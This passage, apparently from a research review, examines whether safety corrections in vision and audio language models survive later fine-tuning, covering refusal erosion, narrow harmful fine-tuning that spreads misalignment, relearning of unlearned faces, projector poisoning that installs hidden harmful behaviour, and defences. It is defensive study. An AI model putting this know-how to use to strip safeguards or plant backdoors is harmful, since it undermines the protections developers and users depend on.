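Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. To measure refusal, they computed a direction r at each layer of the language model:

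r = average activation for refused requests − average activation for answered requests

They then measured how far the activation for each harmful request pointed along r. In Audio Flamingo 3's layer 26, this refusal signal fell from about 186 to about 34 after training on the quarter with the most similar words. When they trained the model on written versions of the same questions, the signal stayed near its original strength, and only 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, harmful requests succeeded more often after training on text (16.4%) than after training on audio (9.4%). The analysis of Qwen2.5-Omni's activations is weak, though, because the original model had answered only one harmful request, so half of the calculation of r depends on a single example.

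The evidence that the models still recognised the harm is less direct. Freezing the encoder guarantees that the language model receives the same information, but the language model may no longer classify a request as harmful. The best evidence that it does is that a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests reduced the success rate from 65.6% to zero in Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The models could apparently still identify such requests, unless the prompt made them refuse more requests of every kind. Testing the prompt on harmless requests would show which explanation is right.

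A better encoder would not have prevented these failures, because the encoders were already passing on the information the language models needed. The finding applies to images only by analogy, but it suggests that repairs to perception and repairs to refusals face different risks from later fine-tuning. If later training freezes the encoder, a perception repair there will keep producing better features. Refusals depend on how the language model responds to those features, so a safety correction probably has to be in the language model, which later training is most likely to change.

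### Narrow harmful data has broad effects

Deliberately harmful data does more damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples of face photos with racist answers to questions about them. They then asked the model unrelated questions, 250 with ordinary images and 150 with text alone. An AI judge scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (no misalignment) to 100.

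| LoRA rank | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

The original model scored 1.4 with images. Misalignment rose with each increase in rank, although going from 128 to 256 added less than a point. The rank-8 model looked almost perfectly safe on text, so a developer who checked only text after fine-tuning would have missed the damage. The two sets contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not a difference as large as 39.1 to 1.2.

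When only 10% of the training data was harmful, the reported score with images was still 39.1 at rank 128. That score and its margin of error are identical to those for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake.

The researchers also found that about 10 directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the misaligned model's activations. They interpret this as a sign that the harmful behaviour occupies a small part of the activation space. If so, a developer might be able to monitor or suppress those directions without disturbing much else. However, the researchers analysed the fine-tuned model's activations rather than how they differed from the original model's. Ordinary activations can also be concentrated in a few directions, so some of this structure may be unrelated to misalignment.

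Attempts to reverse the damage worked only partly. Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated topic lowered the score with images from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting the average difference between the misaligned and original activations at layer 20 lowered it from 70.7 to 50.4. An edit of the same strength at layer 25 lowered it only to 69.1, probably because it made the answers less coherent.

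Harmful training raised the score by 69 points, and a slightly larger amount of safe training lowered it by 30. Safe examples about the original topic might have lowered it further, but the developer may not know what that topic was. Bad behaviour can also survive later fine-tuning, so restoring a lost correction may take more work than preserving it would have.

The experiment doesn't identify which part of the model caused the damage, because the adapters covered both its vision and language layers. It also involved only one round of harmful training, so it doesn't show whether the effects of several rounds would add up.

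### How quickly do models relearn forgotten faces?

Unlearning experiments compare locations more directly. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three public figures while trying to preserve its recognition of seven others. Some of their 13 methods changed all the weights, some only the vision encoder, and some a selected set of weights. They then retrained every version on the same fractions of the forgotten photos, using the original model's answers as labels.

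The next table shows how often seven of the versions named the three people correctly. Before unlearning, the model named them in 77% of photos. The "others" column shows how often each version named the other seven people in their photos after unlearning but before relearning. One per cent of the forgotten training photos is about 12 images.

| Method | Part changed | Others | Forgotten, no relearning | After 1% | After 10% | After 25% |
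|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAZOR | Encoder | 40.3 | 6.0 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| HFRU-SFT | Encoder | 90.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 82.0 |
| HFRU | Encoder | 99.1 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 96.7 |
| MMUnlearner | Selected weights | 86.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| SLUG | One layer | 21.3 | 4.3 | 87.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| UNDIAL | All weights | 2.7 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 96.3 |
| NPO | All weights | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

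Corrections to the vision encoder ranged from very fragile to fairly durable, so location alone does not determine whether a correction lasts. RAZOR, which edits selected parts of the encoder in one or a few steps, failed after fine-tuning on about a dozen photos. HFRU-SFT, which trains the encoder on incorrect labels for the faces it was meant to forget, withstood ten times as many.

NPO largely destroyed the model's ability to name anyone, which is the only reason it looks perfectly durable. MMUnlearner, which updates weights that matter more to the forgotten faces than to other knowledge, best combined durability with retained recognition. But after retraining on a quarter of the data, the MMUnlearner model again gave the forgotten names for nearly half the photos.

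Naming a face is also a narrow test. Lin and colleagues asked whether the person in the photo was, for example, Alex Ferguson. The share of "yes" answers from HFRU's model rose from 4% before relearning to 61% after relearning on 1% of the photos, although the model produced the right name without being given it in only 16% of cases. The encoder's features may have become useful again well before the model began to give names. But the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a general tendency to agree could also explain the rise.

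Lin and colleagues also retrained the models on unrelated images, which is closer to a user fine-tuning a model for another purpose. This mostly did not restore the forgotten faces, as they conclude, but there were exceptions after only 200 images. UNDIAL's model went from naming almost none of the forgotten faces to naming 27% of them, and from 3% of the other faces to 97%. With HFRU, the share of yes answers about the forgotten people rose from 4% to 52%.

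After fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated images, most versions gave the forgotten names even less often, but they also named everyone else less often. HFRU's model named the other seven people in 46% of photos, down from 99%. Forgetting is not much of a success if it persists because the model has become worse at recognising faces in general.

### Does changing only the visual parts help?

In the small example, a developer can make the model forget an object by lowering either the language model's weight, w, or the evidence it receives, f. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 stops the answer but leaves f at 0.9, so later fine-tuning can restore the answer by raising w slightly. If f is lowered to 0.1 instead, w would have to rise above 5, and if f is exactly zero, no weight would be enough. A correction that removes information upstream should therefore resist relearning that changes only the downstream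 parts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, report results in line with this argument. They changed only the visual parts and froze the language model. To protect what the model should still recognise, they added a penalty

β‖f − t‖²

where f is the projector's current output for an image to be retained and t is the original model's output for the same image. The penalty acts directly on the visual features, so the signal does not have to travel back through the frozen language model.

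They then retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten visual data and compared it with models corrected by two other methods. The table gives accuracy on questions about images of the forgotten people.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual parts only | 29.3 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 29.1 | 37.4 | 8.3 |
| MANU, neuron pruning | 38.6 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

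The model treated with MANU had forgotten less to begin with, so it had less to recover. MMUnlearner is a fairer comparison with the visual-only method, and the model treated with it recovered over six times as much. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, MMUnlearner was the most durable of the methods that kept the model useful. The two studies used different models, and one tested real public figures while the other used fictional people whom the model had only recently learned about. A method's durability in one setting apparently doesn't reliably predict its durability in another.

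The visual-only result also reflects both where the correction was made and the particular training method used. Wang, Niu and colleagues also tried their method with the language model trained alongside the visual components. Before relearning, that version still answered 35.6% of questions about forgotten people correctly, compared with 29.8% for the visual-only version. Their main relearning comparison omits it, although it would have come closest to isolating the effect of location.

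Neither study separated relearning in the encoder from relearning in the later parts. A developer could do this by correcting the encoder in one copy of a model, the projector in a second and the language model in a third. They would then run three separate retraining tests from each corrected copy, using the same data but updating a different part each time. These nine combinations would cover all three ways of undoing a correction. The same design would work for refusals or hallucination, and small open models would be enough for a first test.

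### Protecting a correction

The order of training is easy for a developer to control. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which text models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. A developer adapting a model to a new task can therefore do the safety training last, or repeat it. Neither helps once other people fine-tune an open model.

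For that situation, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes defences that the developer applies to text models before release. One defence, which requires no knowledge of the later data, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite such disturbances. In the small example, this would mean trying to give the correction a larger margin.

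A developer who controls the later training has more options. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes three for text models: freezing the weights most important for safety, restricting how far weights can move, and restoring safety afterwards by merging models. Freezing preserves safety but limits how well the model can adapt. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), freezing the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B during training for robot control reduced the model's success rate by 40%. A developer who hardened or repaired an encoder might therefore have to choose between keeping that correction intact and good performance on the new task.

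Protecting only some of the weights is a possible compromise. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals in text models as a form of forgetting, in which new training disturbs weights that safety depends on. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) observed the same loss in multimodal models trained on a series of visual tasks. Their method sorts weights by whether they matter more for safety or for the task, preserves some of each, and constrains new updates to reduce interference. They report that models stayed safer and forgot less than with existing methods.

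Choosing the later training data carefully can also help. When Roh and colleagues trained on the quarter of questions whose wording was least similar to harmful requests, the success rate ended at 3.3% for both Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, slightly below each model's starting rate, but rose from 0.2% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Training on examples with written-out reasoning also did little damage to the two models they tested it on, perhaps because the models sometimes identified the harm while reasoning and changed their response.

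Later training need not overwrite a correction stored as a separate LoRA adapter, because the developer can fine-tune the original model and then add the adapter again. But the adapter was fitted to the old weights and activations, so it may no longer work.

*ProjLens* (2026) shows in LLaVA-1.5 that poisoned training of the projector alone can install hidden harmful behaviour, so freezing the language model isn't a complete defence.

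If a correction fails after later training, a developer can compare the corrected part's output on the same images before and after that training. If a repaired encoder still produces the same features, the fault is downstream, and retraining the projector or language model to use those features may be enough. If the features have changed, the encoder probably needs to be repaired again.
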